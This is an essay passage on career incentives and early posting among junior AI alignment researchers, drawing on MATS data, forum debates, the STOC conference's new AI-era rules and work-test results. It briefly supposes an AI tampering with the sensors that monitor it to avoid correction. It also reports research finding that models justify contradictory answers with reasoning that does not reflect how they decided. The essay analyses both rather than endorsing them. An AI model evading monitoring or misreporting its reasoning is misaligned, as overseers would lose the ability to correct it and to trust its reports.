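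This is the clearest account of a career incentive changing someone's work, but it is one person's memory, generalised to "almost all" junior researchers in a discussion likely to attract people who were unhappy with the field. The complaint was about writing too many papers and studying too little, not about publishing results before checking them. A paper usually takes longer than a forum post, so someone trying to write more papers might even post less often.

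Other people have described the incentive without saying they acted on it. In another discussion, a commenter wrote that researchers could gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions, because alignment forums lack machine learning's established standards. The commenter expected this to reward new terminology, impressive mathematics that proves little, and seeking insiders' approval. But the commenter also thought most people in the field believe the problem is so important that they would not publish purely for their careers if it drew attention away from better research. Both remarks are opinions about other people, and the first was partly a prediction.

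Two people outside the programmes described a similar pull, though neither reported posting anything early. A physics PhD student who read Wentworth's post wanted to contribute and could think of no route except MATS, but feared ending up on the kind of easy problem that Wentworth criticised. Someone considering Anthropic's fellowship noticed a strong urge to do work that others would respect, and was leaning towards thinking that every quick project they could come up with would do more harm than good.

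Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a more recent and much happier account, covers the programme in early 2026. It describes plenty of pressure to work fast but none to post early. Kane's mentors encouraged the team each week to move faster and be more ambitious. Kane often worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, which other trainees later said was longer than average. The motive Kane stresses is a belief that advanced AI will go badly by default.

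Kane concluded that the best preparation for a job search was to work hard on the project and earn a good reference, and expected that reference and "a good paper" to help more than most casual networking. Being able to ask a well-known researcher for comments was another reason to make the paper as good as possible. After the main phase, Kane and a co-author submitted their work to NeurIPS, and Kane planned to add stronger results before looking for a job. Concern about career and reputation seems to have encouraged Kane to do more work on the paper. Kane never mentions pressure to publish early, though this is weaker evidence than if Kane had considered the question and said there was none.

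### How selection could work without strategy

Wentworth's main explanation in the post is a selection model. He did not claim that researchers choose easy problems to impress funders.

1. Alice and Bob finish computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Each joins a programme such as MATS or gets a short grant.
2. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. Bob spends the same time on debate, which he finds exciting.
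3. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no headway and moves to technical governance. In other versions she burns out, or funders see no results and stop paying her.
4. Bob has some small results to show and feels that he is making progress. He carries on, and funders keep paying him.
5. The same thing happens across the field until most of the people left are working on easy problems.

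This could happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems. In each funding round, 10% of those on hard problems and 70% of those on easy ones produce something visible, and funders renew only those people. After one round, 5 people remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones, so 88% of those left work on easy problems. After two rounds, 98% do. If funders had instead renewed 40% of each group, they would have supported the same number of people in the first round and kept the even split.

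In a signalling model, Bob would choose debate because he expected funders to like the results, whereas in Wentworth's model he chooses it because he finds it interesting, whether or not he has thought about funders. If funders stopped rewarding quick results, people who had been signalling would change their plans at once. If only selection were at work, individuals would carry on as before, and the field would change only as people joined and left. The researcher who blamed short grants for a delayed change of course was describing a personal response to funding, which fits an incentive better than selection.

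Wentworth's model concerns which problems people choose, but a similar process could favour people who post early. If one trainee habitually posts after three weeks and another after six months, a selector who decides in week ten will see a post from only the first. If selectors reward posts, more people who post early will stay in the field. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories deteriorated in much the same way.

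The MATS extension probably does little of this selecting, because it accepts about 80% of applicants. Most of the effect would have to come from later grants and jobs, or from trainees like Alice who decide not to continue, so a programme could lose its most careful people without rejecting any of them.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. In his example, Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that nobody would notice the problem and training could not correct it. She briefly looks for a solution that does not rely on sensors, sees no way to begin and returns to something easier. She then finds a justification, perhaps that the easier version is still useful progress, or her friends treat her work as worthwhile and she stops thinking about it. Carol would do this even if selectors ignored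 posts, so changing how programmes select people would not help her.

### Replies to Wentworth

Several critics argued that Wentworth had mistaken good judgement for a lack of courage. A later reviewer on LessWrong wrote that researchers are often right to prefer problems they can make progress on. Wentworth had allowed for this, noting that the selection model works the same way whether or not the easy problems are the right ones to work on. The model's explanation of why a kind of work is common therefore doesn't show that the work is bad.

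Another commenter objected that Wentworth's example had assumed that Alice was right to give up and that Bob had achieved nothing important, when the theoretical objections to both research programmes fall well short of proving them hopeless. Alice might have stopped at the first obstacle. The winter 2026 MATS team that trained models to debate was working on Bob's topic, and its update reported a problem with the judge as well as a gain in accuracy. Small, tangible results can reveal difficulties that researchers would miss in months of thinking.

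Others pointed out that theoretical work often lacks reliable feedback. A researcher can spend a year on elegant mathematics without learning whether it will apply to a real system. On this view, a visible result is useful to the researcher as well as to funders.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, argued that most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Gao added that some ideas that later proved important to language models got little attention at first, citing many academics' dislike of GPT-2 and an early paper on how models improve with scale that went almost unnoticed. Wentworth replied that the amount of poor work mattered less than which work spreads, and that in alignment poor work spreads more successfully than good work. Wentworth thought most interpretability work was poor too, but that interpretability suffered less from this problem.

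Wentworth and the reviewer also disagreed about how well prepared trainees were. Wentworth blamed recruitment through university clubs, which in Wentworth's view brought in fairly typical science undergraduates who lacked the technical background for the hardest problems. The reviewer said this was not true of MATS trainees. MATS's survey of its early alumni partly supports the reviewer, since 60% of respondents had a master's degree or a PhD. But it does not settle the dispute, because Wentworth had set the bar at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and did not think a doctorate in machine learning was enough.

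The remedies have problems too. One commenter suggested, by comparison with Einstein and Darwin, that the best research may produce nothing visible for years. Another pointed out that grantmakers would then have no obvious way to tell researchers doing such work from those who are stuck, and had no solution. Under the former researcher's plan to bet on people, funders would still have to judge them, and without published work they would probably rely more on references and reputation.

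The reception of *The Field of AI Alignment* is a little evidence of what forum readers reward. The critical reviewer guessed that readers voted it up to 328 points only because it was so provocative. A second reviewer found much of it insightful, including the account of newcomers turning away from hard problems. If the first reviewer is right, LessWrong readers reward striking claims from established researchers too, and a newcomer might learn to write that way from reading the site.

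### Having something to show

An argument about Anthropic's fellows programme dealt more directly with why trainees publish. A critic objected that some of the fellows' papers were not really safety research. A defender accepted that about one project in six had ended up mainly about something else, and that another one in six could help make AI more capable as well as safer. The defender wrote that research often goes somewhere unexpected, and asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project should "just not publish, having nothing to show for their fellowship".

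The defender evidently thought it reasonable for fellows to want something to show, and expected readers to agree. But the defender also argued on scientific grounds that withholding a paper would bury any safety findings in it. The question was whether to publish work that had drifted off topic, so the exchange is weak evidence on whether fellows publish too soon. Anthropic's programme also aims for public output, so a fellow who publishes may just be following the programme's aim.

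One participant in the discussion argued that money and reputation can skew research at AI companies without anyone intending it, because people are good at finding honourable reasons to do what benefits them. Another replied that people are more often simply wrong, and that anyone alleging a hidden motive needs additional evidence. Likewise, trainees who sincerely deny posting for career reasons may be mistaken, but the fact that posting helps their careers does not prove that this was why they did it.

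In 2024 there was a dispute over how to judge AI Safety Camp as a whole, a part-time programme that places newcomers in teams under a research lead. A sceptic noted that only two of the papers in its fundraising appeal had appeared after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop.

One of the camp's founders replied that programmes can manipulate prestige and that most of the alignment research people now value did not first appear in peer-reviewed journals. The camp existed to let people learn by doing research and find out whether it suited them. Its organisers had not tried to maximise publications, though they used publications as a basic check on whether later editions were getting worse. The founder suggested that critics look at a list of about 50 outputs, including forum posts.

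The sceptic lacked the time and expertise to assess most of those posts and preferred not to rely on personal judgement, which might be biased. Peer review at least offered a basic check. The sceptic did examine one post, about limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal, and estimated that it had taken 24 weeks of full-time work. It seemed slightly weaker than a post the sceptic had written in nine weeks. A member of the team corrected the estimate to 12–15 weeks and said the team were beginners who worked part-time and spent much of that time learning.

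This exchange shows that pressure to publish can come from donors as well as from trainees' own ambitions. If donors judge programmes by the number of papers or posts, programmes have a reason to encourage trainees to publish, even when continuing the project would teach them more. The founder said that AI Safety Camp resisted this pressure. MATS puts its publication total on its website, but that doesn't show that it pushes trainees to publish before they are ready.

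### Other reasons to post early

Career motives are one of at least seven explanations for early posts. These explanations lead to different predictions about when posts will appear and who will write them.

| Explanation | When early posts would appear | Who would write them |
|---|---|---|
| Career motives | Shortly before selectors decide | Mainly trainees who still need a place, grant or job |
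| Programme deadlines | Near the end of each cohort | Trainees with and without jobs waiting |
| Conference dates | Near submission deadlines | Trainees and senior researchers alike |
| Mentors' wishes | At a similar stage of each project | Trainees who share a mentor |
| Practice and feedback | While the project can still change | Mainly beginners |
| Forum custom | Throughout the year | Regular users of the forum, whatever their seniority |
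| Urgency about AI | Throughout the year | People who expect dangerous AI soon, whatever their job |

Programme deadlines are the explanation hardest to separate from career motives. A symposium is a good reason to finish a write-up, even for someone with a permanent job. But decisions about MATS extensions fall close to the final presentations, so a burst of posts in those weeks would fit either explanation.

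Conference dates probably explain when many finished papers appear. Kane reported that many trainees from the winter 2026 cohort had submitted to NeurIPS and expected their preprints to follow soon. A cluster of preprints after that deadline would suggest that the conference determined their timing, but it would not rule out a career motive, since a conference paper is also a credential.

A mentor can influence both what a trainee works on and when they publish it. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page, trainees develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent over the programme. Kane's mentors wanted quick experiments but also encouraged a long search for a good idea. In the argument about Anthropic's fellows, one of the programme's defenders did not expect junior people who wanted a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor. If that is right,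 a trainee whose mentor wants to publish early may go along with it for career reasons.

Some early posts, such as the July 2025 MATS summary labelled "for feedback", are plainly requests for help. Beginners also need practice in writing up research, although they could get some feedback and practice by showing a draft to a mentor.

Some people on alignment forums encourage rough posts. One organisation said it was publishing interpretability work more quickly because researchers had a lot of useful knowledge from short experiments that they never shared. It urged others to post results that were "not completely polished". A researcher replied that they hoped to see many more rough posts, but admitted to having mostly procrastinated over writing them. People rarely state their reasons for publishing early, and here the stated reason was to share knowledge. But it came from an organisation,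 which did not face a trainee's career pressures.

Concern about AI could itself make researchers less careful. In *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest* (2026), an AI safety researcher worries that, because they think little time is left, colleagues will accept code from an AI model without reading it, ignore an odd result or simplify a paper to reach more readers. The researcher's main example is Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who published fabricated stem-cell results in 2005. The researcher suspects that Hwang could not bear to disappoint the patients who were counting on a cure.

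Hwang also had fame, large grants and hopes of a Nobel Prize, so his case does not separate concern for others from ambition. One commenter objected that the case was about dishonesty, and that honest researchers might reasonably do rougher work when time is short. Another said urgency had made their own alignment work worse, because they started from any result they could imagine being useful and worked backwards. Neither the essay nor the comments include any measure of whether standards had fallen. If urgency is the main reason trainees post early, secure funding would not slow them down much.

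### What a count of posts could show

No available data distinguish between these explanations. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's late 2025 alumni survey, covers the jobs, funding and publications of 123 alumni, and how they thought MATS had helped them. It does not report when they posted relative to their projects, or why.

Too few authors give reasons in their posts to show whether trainees post early for their careers. The debate team mentioned logistics without giving details, and the July 2025 summary's author wanted feedback. An author hoping for a job would have little reason to say so in the post, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence against career motives.

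A researcher could start counting early posts from LessWrong's list of posts about MATS, which gives each post's date and score. They would have to remove staff announcements, match each remaining author to a cohort and work out how many weeks into the programme the post appeared. Posts that link to a finished paper would need a separate category. The list would also leave out work that went straight to arXiv and projects that nobody published.

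The scores could help test whether eye-catching posts do better. A February 2023 post called "SolidGoldMagikarp", about strange words that caused language models to behave oddly, has 679 points. An August 2022 proposal for testing a mathematical definition of an agent has 21. Two posts are too few to prove anything, and the popular one reported a real discovery while the other was only a plan. A fair test would ask readers who could not see the scores to rate how carefully the authors had checked each result.

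To tell whether trainees post early for their careers, MATS would need to know which of them already had a job or a PhD place when they posted, as well as the dates of the posts. Kane guessed that 10 to 15% of the winter 2026 cohort received job offers during the main phase or shortly afterwards, which would be about 9 to 13 of its 87 trainees. That is too few to compare reliably with the rest, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts. It would also have to record when each offer arrived.

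## Is early posting worthwhile whatever the motive?

Early posts can be good for the field even if career pressure produced them. Wanting to impress a funder or get a job doesn't make a trainee's experiment wrong, and a post that helps another researcher avoid a dead end saves the same amount of time whatever the motive. Whether early posts help the field depends mostly on how often they are wrong and who finds out about the errors.

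### What readers and authors gain

Researchers who post early get criticism sooner. A former neuroscientist, commenting on David Krueger's *Publish or Perish* (2023), called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can read the comments under a forum post. Early criticism matters especially to trainees, because someone who hears an objection in week five of a ten-week project may still have time to fix the problem.

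Other findings stay in private documents, often because nobody pays for the write-up. One research organisation explained that its clients fund the studies they commission but not the extra work of publishing them. For staff at AI companies, the obstacle is internal review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts. Trainees are probably freer to publish, unless a mentor's employer has a say. A career reward can motivate a write-up that nobody will fund, although the 78% of early MATS alumni who doubted they would otherwise have published may have meant that they would not have done the research at all.

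Authors also discover what they have not understood by writing. In an older essay for biologists, also called *Publish or Perish*, Phil Clapham (2005) argued that writing up methods and results makes researchers think about their work far more deeply than preparing a talk does. Clapham had full papers in mind, and a trainee who writes a post in an afternoon will get less of this benefit. A trainee would also get much of it from a draft that only the mentor reads.

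People without a known university or supervisor gain the most from being able to post, which is why Neel Nanda recommends public work to them as a credential. A post doesn't have to be exciting to be useful. One writer of literature reviews on LessWrong said that reviews without a firm conclusion got only 40 to 70 points, but people often asked the writer to do more.

### Do researchers publish too much or too little?

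Krueger, a machine-learning academic, argues for papers rather than quick posts. Krueger's post summarises several conversations in which alignment researchers outside academia say they can just talk to each other, don't know how to write machine-learning papers and are too busy to learn. Krueger replies that they are missing potential contributors, and concludes that their funding should depend on producing legible output. Krueger also suspects that not publishing protects these researchers from competition, since newcomers then have to go through them. A reader objected that newcomers only have to follow a link to the Alignment Forum.

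A critic who worked on both alignment and neuroscience thought conference papers might not be worth everyone's time. A defender of Krueger answered that the critic had considered only what the author gains and loses. Most of the benefit of publication goes to other people, so authors who consider only themselves will publish too little.

Suppose a clear write-up takes a trainee two weeks, is worth one week of work to the trainee's career and saves ten other researchers half a week each. The trainee loses a week by writing it, but researchers as a whole, including the trainee, gain four.

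The critic replied that everyone has an incentive to make too little "actual progress" relative to "legible signs of progress", because grants, jobs and status come from the legible signs. A paper can be one of these signs while containing hardly any actual progress.

Researchers may write both too few clear accounts of real findings and too many papers that mainly look good on a CV. The defender agreed that people put too much effort into looking productive.

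They still disagreed about how researchers should divide their time between working things out, explaining them to others worried about AI catastrophe, and explaining them to the wider machine-learning community. The critic suspected that the field already spent slightly too much time on the wider community, and thought that getting a paper into a conference could halve the time some people had for the other two. The defender thought that people explained their work badly even to colleagues, in "sub-par forum posts", and that peer reviewers would quickly demolish some of it for repeating existing research or not being fully thought out. Both thought that posting a paper on arXiv without peer review was sometimes a good compromise.

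Neither was defending hasty posts, but tying grants to legible output would encourage them as well as careful write-ups, unless selectors could tell the two apart. One commenter objected that thousands of researchers already work under such a condition, and that funders should impose it only if they are sure publishing is more valuable than whatever it replaces.

### Can readers filter out weak posts?

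Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks the field can cope with more weak work. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) argues that if forums fill up with poor posts, moderators can become stricter or change how much a post's karma (its score from readers' votes) affects its visibility, and that grantmakers and later-stage programmes can keep their standards high. The essay is a defence of rapid growth of the field, not of early posting in particular. Kidd calls it "hot takes" and acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder in the field.

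A critic replied that people the field rejects will feel they deserved its resources and look for ways past its filters, which makes almost every method of judging talent less reliable. Kidd had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, and noted that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic thought a falling rate was what one would expect if pressure on the filter were growing. If the critic is right, karma would become less informative once selectors relied on it, because trainees would start writing for karma.

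Even without such gaming, karma is a loose guide to quality. One reader compared it with the votes in LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author, so karma accounted for 13% to 18% of the variation in review votes. The comparison covered only nominated posts, and this restricted range probably weakened the correlation, but some people presumably voted both times, which would strengthen it. Review votes also measure whether readers still value a post rather than whether it is correct.

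In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah warned readers not to rely on karma alone to judge whether a post is correct, and listed posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose reasoning Shah found faulty. Shah thought someone else would probably have raised the same objections to the weakest examples, but did not think so for the clear ones. If that is right, some bad arguments go unchallenged unless a particular expert happens to read them.

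*Karma Police* offers some evidence in karma's favour, concluding from a simple analysis of the Effective Altruism Forum that its karma system "does okay". But karma reflects a post's appeal to the whole audience, so specialist work tends to score lower, a problem discussed in *Forum karma overrates some posts*. The writer of literature reviews had also received high scores both for a big claim and for retracting it, so a selector who looked only at karma would have been impressed both times.

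Comments can make up for some of this for selectors who read them. One LessWrong reader pointed out that popular posts with errors often have popular comments explaining the errors, and in one case the comment had outscored the post by a point.

Volunteers do most of this checking. People wrote 4,826 posts on LessWrong in 2024, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. Readers nominated 671 of them, and 196, or 4% of all posts, received at least one review and a positive vote total. Only 94 people wrote reviews. LessWrong holds this review about a year after the posts appear, by which time the people selecting most trainees will have made their decisions.

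Ordinary reading also takes time. If 500 people spend ten minutes each on a trainee's post, they spend 83 hours in total, or about two working weeks. If the post has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong post is worth nothing to them, they can expect to waste 33 of those hours. A check that would catch the mistake in less than 33 hours is worth doing before posting, even though the trainee does the work for the readers' benefit. With 50 readers, the expected waste is only about three hours, and it may be more efficient to post first and ask for help. Trainees can't know how many readers they will get, but a striking claim is likely to attract more, so it deserves more checking.

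### Two corrections, one quick and one slow

There seems to be no well-documented case of a trainee's post being corrected through comments, or of a trainee's claim spreading before it turned out to be wrong. The two closest cases concern *chain of thought*, the text in which an AI model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading this text, but that works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

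The quick correction was to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post by nostalgebraist, an established writer on language models. The post describes an earlier experiment as if the model's written reasoning had stayed about the same while a hidden bias changed its answers. A reader called Reed commented that this was not entirely true. nostalgebraist replied at length and added a note beside the passage for later readers, calling the account "incorrect/confused" but saying that the post's main conclusions still held.

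The correction was easy to make because little depended on the mistake. A trainee whose only post depends on the disputed result would have more reason to defend it, as in Prendergast and Stole's model.

The slow correction was to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a preprint by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, including Neel Nanda. It is unclear whether any of its lead authors were trainees at the time. The researchers asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers should be no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both and gave a plausible argument each time.

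The first version reported contradictions of this kind in 30.6% of question pairs for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 15.8% for DeepSeek R1. A workshop version reported 16.3% and 5.3%, and the final version, published at ICML in 2026, reported 1.84% and 0.37%.

Ambiguous questions may explain part of the fall. If two books are the same length, for example, a model should answer "no" both when asked whether the first is longer and when asked whether the second is. The final version filters out pairs like this, though other changes to the method could also have lowered the figures.

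The original numbers had already spread. The website aimodels-fyi summarised the first version under the headline *AI Models Often Fake Their Step-by-Step Reasoning, Study Shows*, and its summary still gives 30.6% and 15.8%. Anyone using those figures to decide whether to trust a model's reasoning would think Sonnet 3.7 contradicted itself on nearly one pair in three, but the later estimate is about one in 54. A researcher who chose Sonnet 3.7 to study the problem might have found far fewer examples than expected.

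The basic finding that models sometimes justify contradictory answers held up, however, and other researchers could start investigating it more than a year before the conference paper appeared. Waiting for the final version would have avoided the misleading percentages but delayed that work.

### When an early post helps

Modest claims are more likely to survive later checks. The preprint's title said only that the reasoning was "not always" faithful, which is still true at 0.37%. A trainee with a similar early result could show several contradictory answers and hold back the percentage until someone had read a sample of the questions to check for ambiguity.

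Authors can also state how confident they are. *Why I prefer public conversations* encourages people to share even ideas that seem unimportant and to indicate how good they think each piece is. *Karma Police* opens by stating 80% confidence and raises the possibility of bets. But a caveat helps only readers who see it, and aimodels-fyi's headline changed "not always faithful" to "often fake". Trainees can make a caveat less likely to be missed or dropped by putting it in the title, next to the result.

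Arcuschin and colleagues released their code and data, so another team can test the result with different questions or a different threshold for a contradiction. Their later checks show why such testing is useful. When they collected many more answers from eight of the models, on average only 76% of the pairs they had flagged still met their criteria. A second, stronger AI judge agreed with the first on 99.3% of responses, so their marking was probably not the main problem.

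Early posting also brings correction only if someone is able and willing to check the work. In a comment on Transformer's article about the field's insularity, a reader who runs an AI safety programme wrote that researchers emphasise fast "progress" too much and spend too little time checking their reasoning and assumptions. Trainees can make checking more likely by asking specific people to look for mistakes, as the winter 2026 debate team did with its draft. If a result depends on a model that outsiders can't use, or on mathematics that only a few people can follow, posting it early is unlikely to bring much correction, and the trainee would do better to send it first to people who can check it.

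## How can selectors judge trainees when AI makes write-ups cheap?

Language models can now write a project's code, analyse its results and draft the text, so a careful write-up gives selectors weaker evidence than it used to that its authors did most of the thinking.

In the earlier example based on Spence's model, a reputation for being strong was worth five weeks of work, and a careful write-up took a strong trainee two weeks and a weak one eight. If AI cuts only the weak trainee's time, to three weeks, weak trainees also gain by publishing, as long as selectors still treat a careful write-up as proof of ability.

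Selectors would eventually notice and give write-ups less credit. If half of all trainees are strong and everyone publishes, each author looks average, and a write-up is worth two and a half weeks of a trainee's time. A weak trainee spends three weeks on one, so some would stop publishing. The share of weak trainees who publish would settle at two thirds, because 60% of authors are then strong and a write-up is worth three weeks. If AI cut the weak trainee's time below two and a half weeks, everyone would publish and selectors would learn nothing from whether a trainee had published.

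A selector could respond by asking for two write-ups, which would take a weak trainee six weeks and a strong one four. Six weeks is more than the reputation is worth, so strong trainees could again distinguish themselves, but their net gain would fall from three weeks to one. If AI cut the time to one week per write-up for both groups, asking for more would never separate them, because both would be willing to produce the same number.

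### A model of research assistants

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, analyses a similar problem in economics, where many people now work as research assistants, often for two years, before applying for a PhD. The pay is low for their skills, and they mainly hope to earn a strong recommendation letter from the professor they work for. Wang's model has three stages.

1. A professor decides how much to invest in AI and how many assistants to hire.
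2. Each assistant, who knows their own ability, decides whether to work hard. The professor sees only the output and writes a good or bad letter.
3. Admissions committees fill a fixed number of places using the letters, so each good letter is worth less when there are more of them.

Let *B* be the value to an assistant of the better admission chances that hard work brings, and let *H* and *L* be the burden of hard work for assistants of high and low ability. The letters sort assistants correctly only if *H* ≤ *B* ≤ *L*. In the write-up example, *H* was 2, *B* was 5 and *L* was 8, until AI brought *L* down to 3, below *B*. Wang calls this effect "leveling". AI can also help able assistants more than others, which makes sorting easier, so in this model AI does not necessarily spoil the signal.

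Because the number of places is fixed, admissions work like a tournament. Suppose 200 people with good letters compete for 100 places, so half get in. If AI doubles the number of people with good letters to 400, only a quarter get in, even though nobody has become a worse researcher. Each professor still has a reason to use AI to raise an assistant's output, since an assistant who went without it would fall behind. Wang describes the result as an arms race that can leave assistants worse off even though they produce more.

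Competition to publish does not have to make work hastier. Wang cites evidence that submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while acceptance rates fell from about 15% to 6%. Over the same period, papers nearly tripled in length and journals demanded much more revision, including extra checks. Trainees might likewise compete to be careful if selectors asked what they had checked.

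Wang uses the term "effort laundering" for an assistant's use of AI to produce a polished literature review or tidy code with little thought. The professor cannot easily tell the result from the work of a capable assistant who tried hard. An alignment trainee could similarly publish a post with clean plots and sensible caveats but be unable to explain why the experiment needed a particular control. Wang suggests making the research process visible, disclosing AI use, and holding a limited number of oral examinations and replication checks.

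This model is theoretical, so it can't show how common effort laundering is. It also assumes that new ideas always need a person, which already looks doubtful in theoretical computer science. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) reports that work done almost entirely by AI and good enough for a major conference is becoming more frequent.

### What selectors are seeing

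Many applicants to MATS appear to have used AI to write their applications. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, part of the unsigned MATS analysis that the programme has not publicly acknowledged, covers 2,104 applicants for summer 2026. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged at least one answer from 37% of them. It flagged about half of answers to the technical governance questions, but only 7% to 12% of writing samples. Applicants may have taken more care over their samples, or written them before AI tools were good enough to help.

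Mentors were less likely to want applicants whose answers Pangram flagged as AI-written. On the question that most applicants answered, mentors ranked 5.1% of people with a flagged answer as candidates they might take, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. The author could not tell whether reviewers had penalised AI use or the answers were worse. Pangram can also be wrong, particularly about people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English.

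LessWrong uses Pangram for automated checks too. But a detector can at best establish whether a model wrote the words. A trainee who ran a careful experiment and let a model describe it would fail the check, while one who took a model's idea and wrote it up by hand would pass.

Some employers have met the same problem with public portfolios. Tom MacWright, quoted by Willison (2026), described applications that seemed partly AI-written and linked to an AI-generated portfolio site, which linked to AI-generated code projects. The notes recording each code change were AI-generated too. His reaction was "I don't know anything about these people." This is one person's experience, but it suggests that selectors who ask for a record of the research process may receive an AI-written one.

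### STOC's new rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of AI. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee wrote that it had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

Submissions to other conferences have grown quickly too. They rose by 50% in a year at SODA and by 66% at ITCS, which also cover theoretical computer science. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

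STOC's committee blames the extra papers on AI tools that let people write about important problems without understanding them. The totals don't show how many of the extra papers came from such people, or how good those papers are. If Feige is right about their quality, selectors have a harder task than rejecting bad papers, because even a correct and important result may reveal little about its named authors.

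The committee voted for five changes, which it calls experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, which the conference had hidden from reviewers since 2023. Submissions are public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Every paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

The rule making submissions public is the one most directly concerned with haste. The committee wants complete papers, not "unfinished drafts rushed to meet the deadline". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, explains that authors could once submit preliminary results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on work they saw in confidence. Now that rivals can read everything, some authors may hold results back, and others may use AI to extend them sooner. Trainees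 who hope selectors will notice their forum posts want publicity, so the same rule would do little to slow them down.

The five-paper limit would rarely affect trainees either, since most have only one or two projects. It restricts senior researchers with many co-authors, although Fortnow worries that students with a busy adviser could lose out.

The video is the more promising idea for judging trainees. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and show an author presenting the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

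Fortnow thinks the video will discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but fears that reviewers will mark down authors who are not native English speakers. An author could also read out an AI-written script, but Fortnow expects viewers to notice. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos help reviewers tell which authors understand their own work.

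Limits on submissions can affect newcomers most. ICLR is restricting papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors. The previous year, its organisers rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But they also said that many such papers were excellent. A trainee working alone might face the restriction, though having an established mentor as co-author would probably avoid it.

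### Work tests

Selectors can use a work test to see how someone tackles a problem without relying on a public record. For summer 2026, many MATS mentors used a "research taste" test in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of the same unsigned MATS analysis, gives results for 393 applicants.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
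|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test's AUC for predicting which applicants mentors would rank was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. MATS's combined score did about as well on the same people, at 0.62. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both might work better than using either alone. But the largest improvement from adding part of the test was only about 0.05, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

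These figures measure mentors' preferences, not the quality of applicants' later research. Mentors may also have seen the test scores before ranking people, which would make some of the agreement between scores and rankings circular. Many applicants never took the test, which was optional for each mentor's group of projects, so the result may not hold for the whole pool.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the applicants caught misusing AI scored about as well as those in the top grade. Mentors mostly turned them down, but only because someone had flagged them. Anyone who misused AI without being caught probably got a top grade.

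A selector could supervise the test to prevent AI use, or allow AI and set a harder test. Allowing AI is closer to how trainees will work, but it favours people who can pay for better models. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow raises the same worry about papers, asking whether departments are now "rewarding good prompting and access to the pricier AI models".

Work tests should reduce the urge to post early if selectors use them in place of public records, because an applicant with no posts can then compete with someone who has ten. If selectors asked for the test and still read the posts, applicants would do both. Work tests also take applicants less time than writing posts. If all 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 took a four-hour test, they would spend about four years of working time between them, a tenth of what they would spend if each took a week to write a post.

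Different selection methods also find different people. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 of Neel Nanda's trainees failed the central scoring, yet mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. A central score binding on every mentor would therefore have excluded people whom an experienced researcher wanted. This doesn't prove that Nanda's method is better, because Nanda was partly confirming an earlier choice.

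### Research plans

Programmes could also grade trainees on their research plans. This would help trainees with slow projects, because they can write a good plan before they have results, and it would give trainees less reason to publish something before an extension decision.

The evidence for using these grades is poor. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' grades for research plans with mentors' overall ratings of trainees. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts of 72 to 98 people. Chance could easily produce the two lower figures. The grades also had almost no correlation with later publications (−0.04 to 0.08).

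The grades could still be useful despite their weak correlation with mentors' ratings. Reviewers considered partly whether a project would reduce the danger from AI, while mentors may care more about whether the trainee gets experiments to work. Every trainee in the comparison had also passed a demanding selection process, which would weaken the correlation. But a programme that used these grades to choose people for extensions would have little reason to think it was choosing the best researchers.

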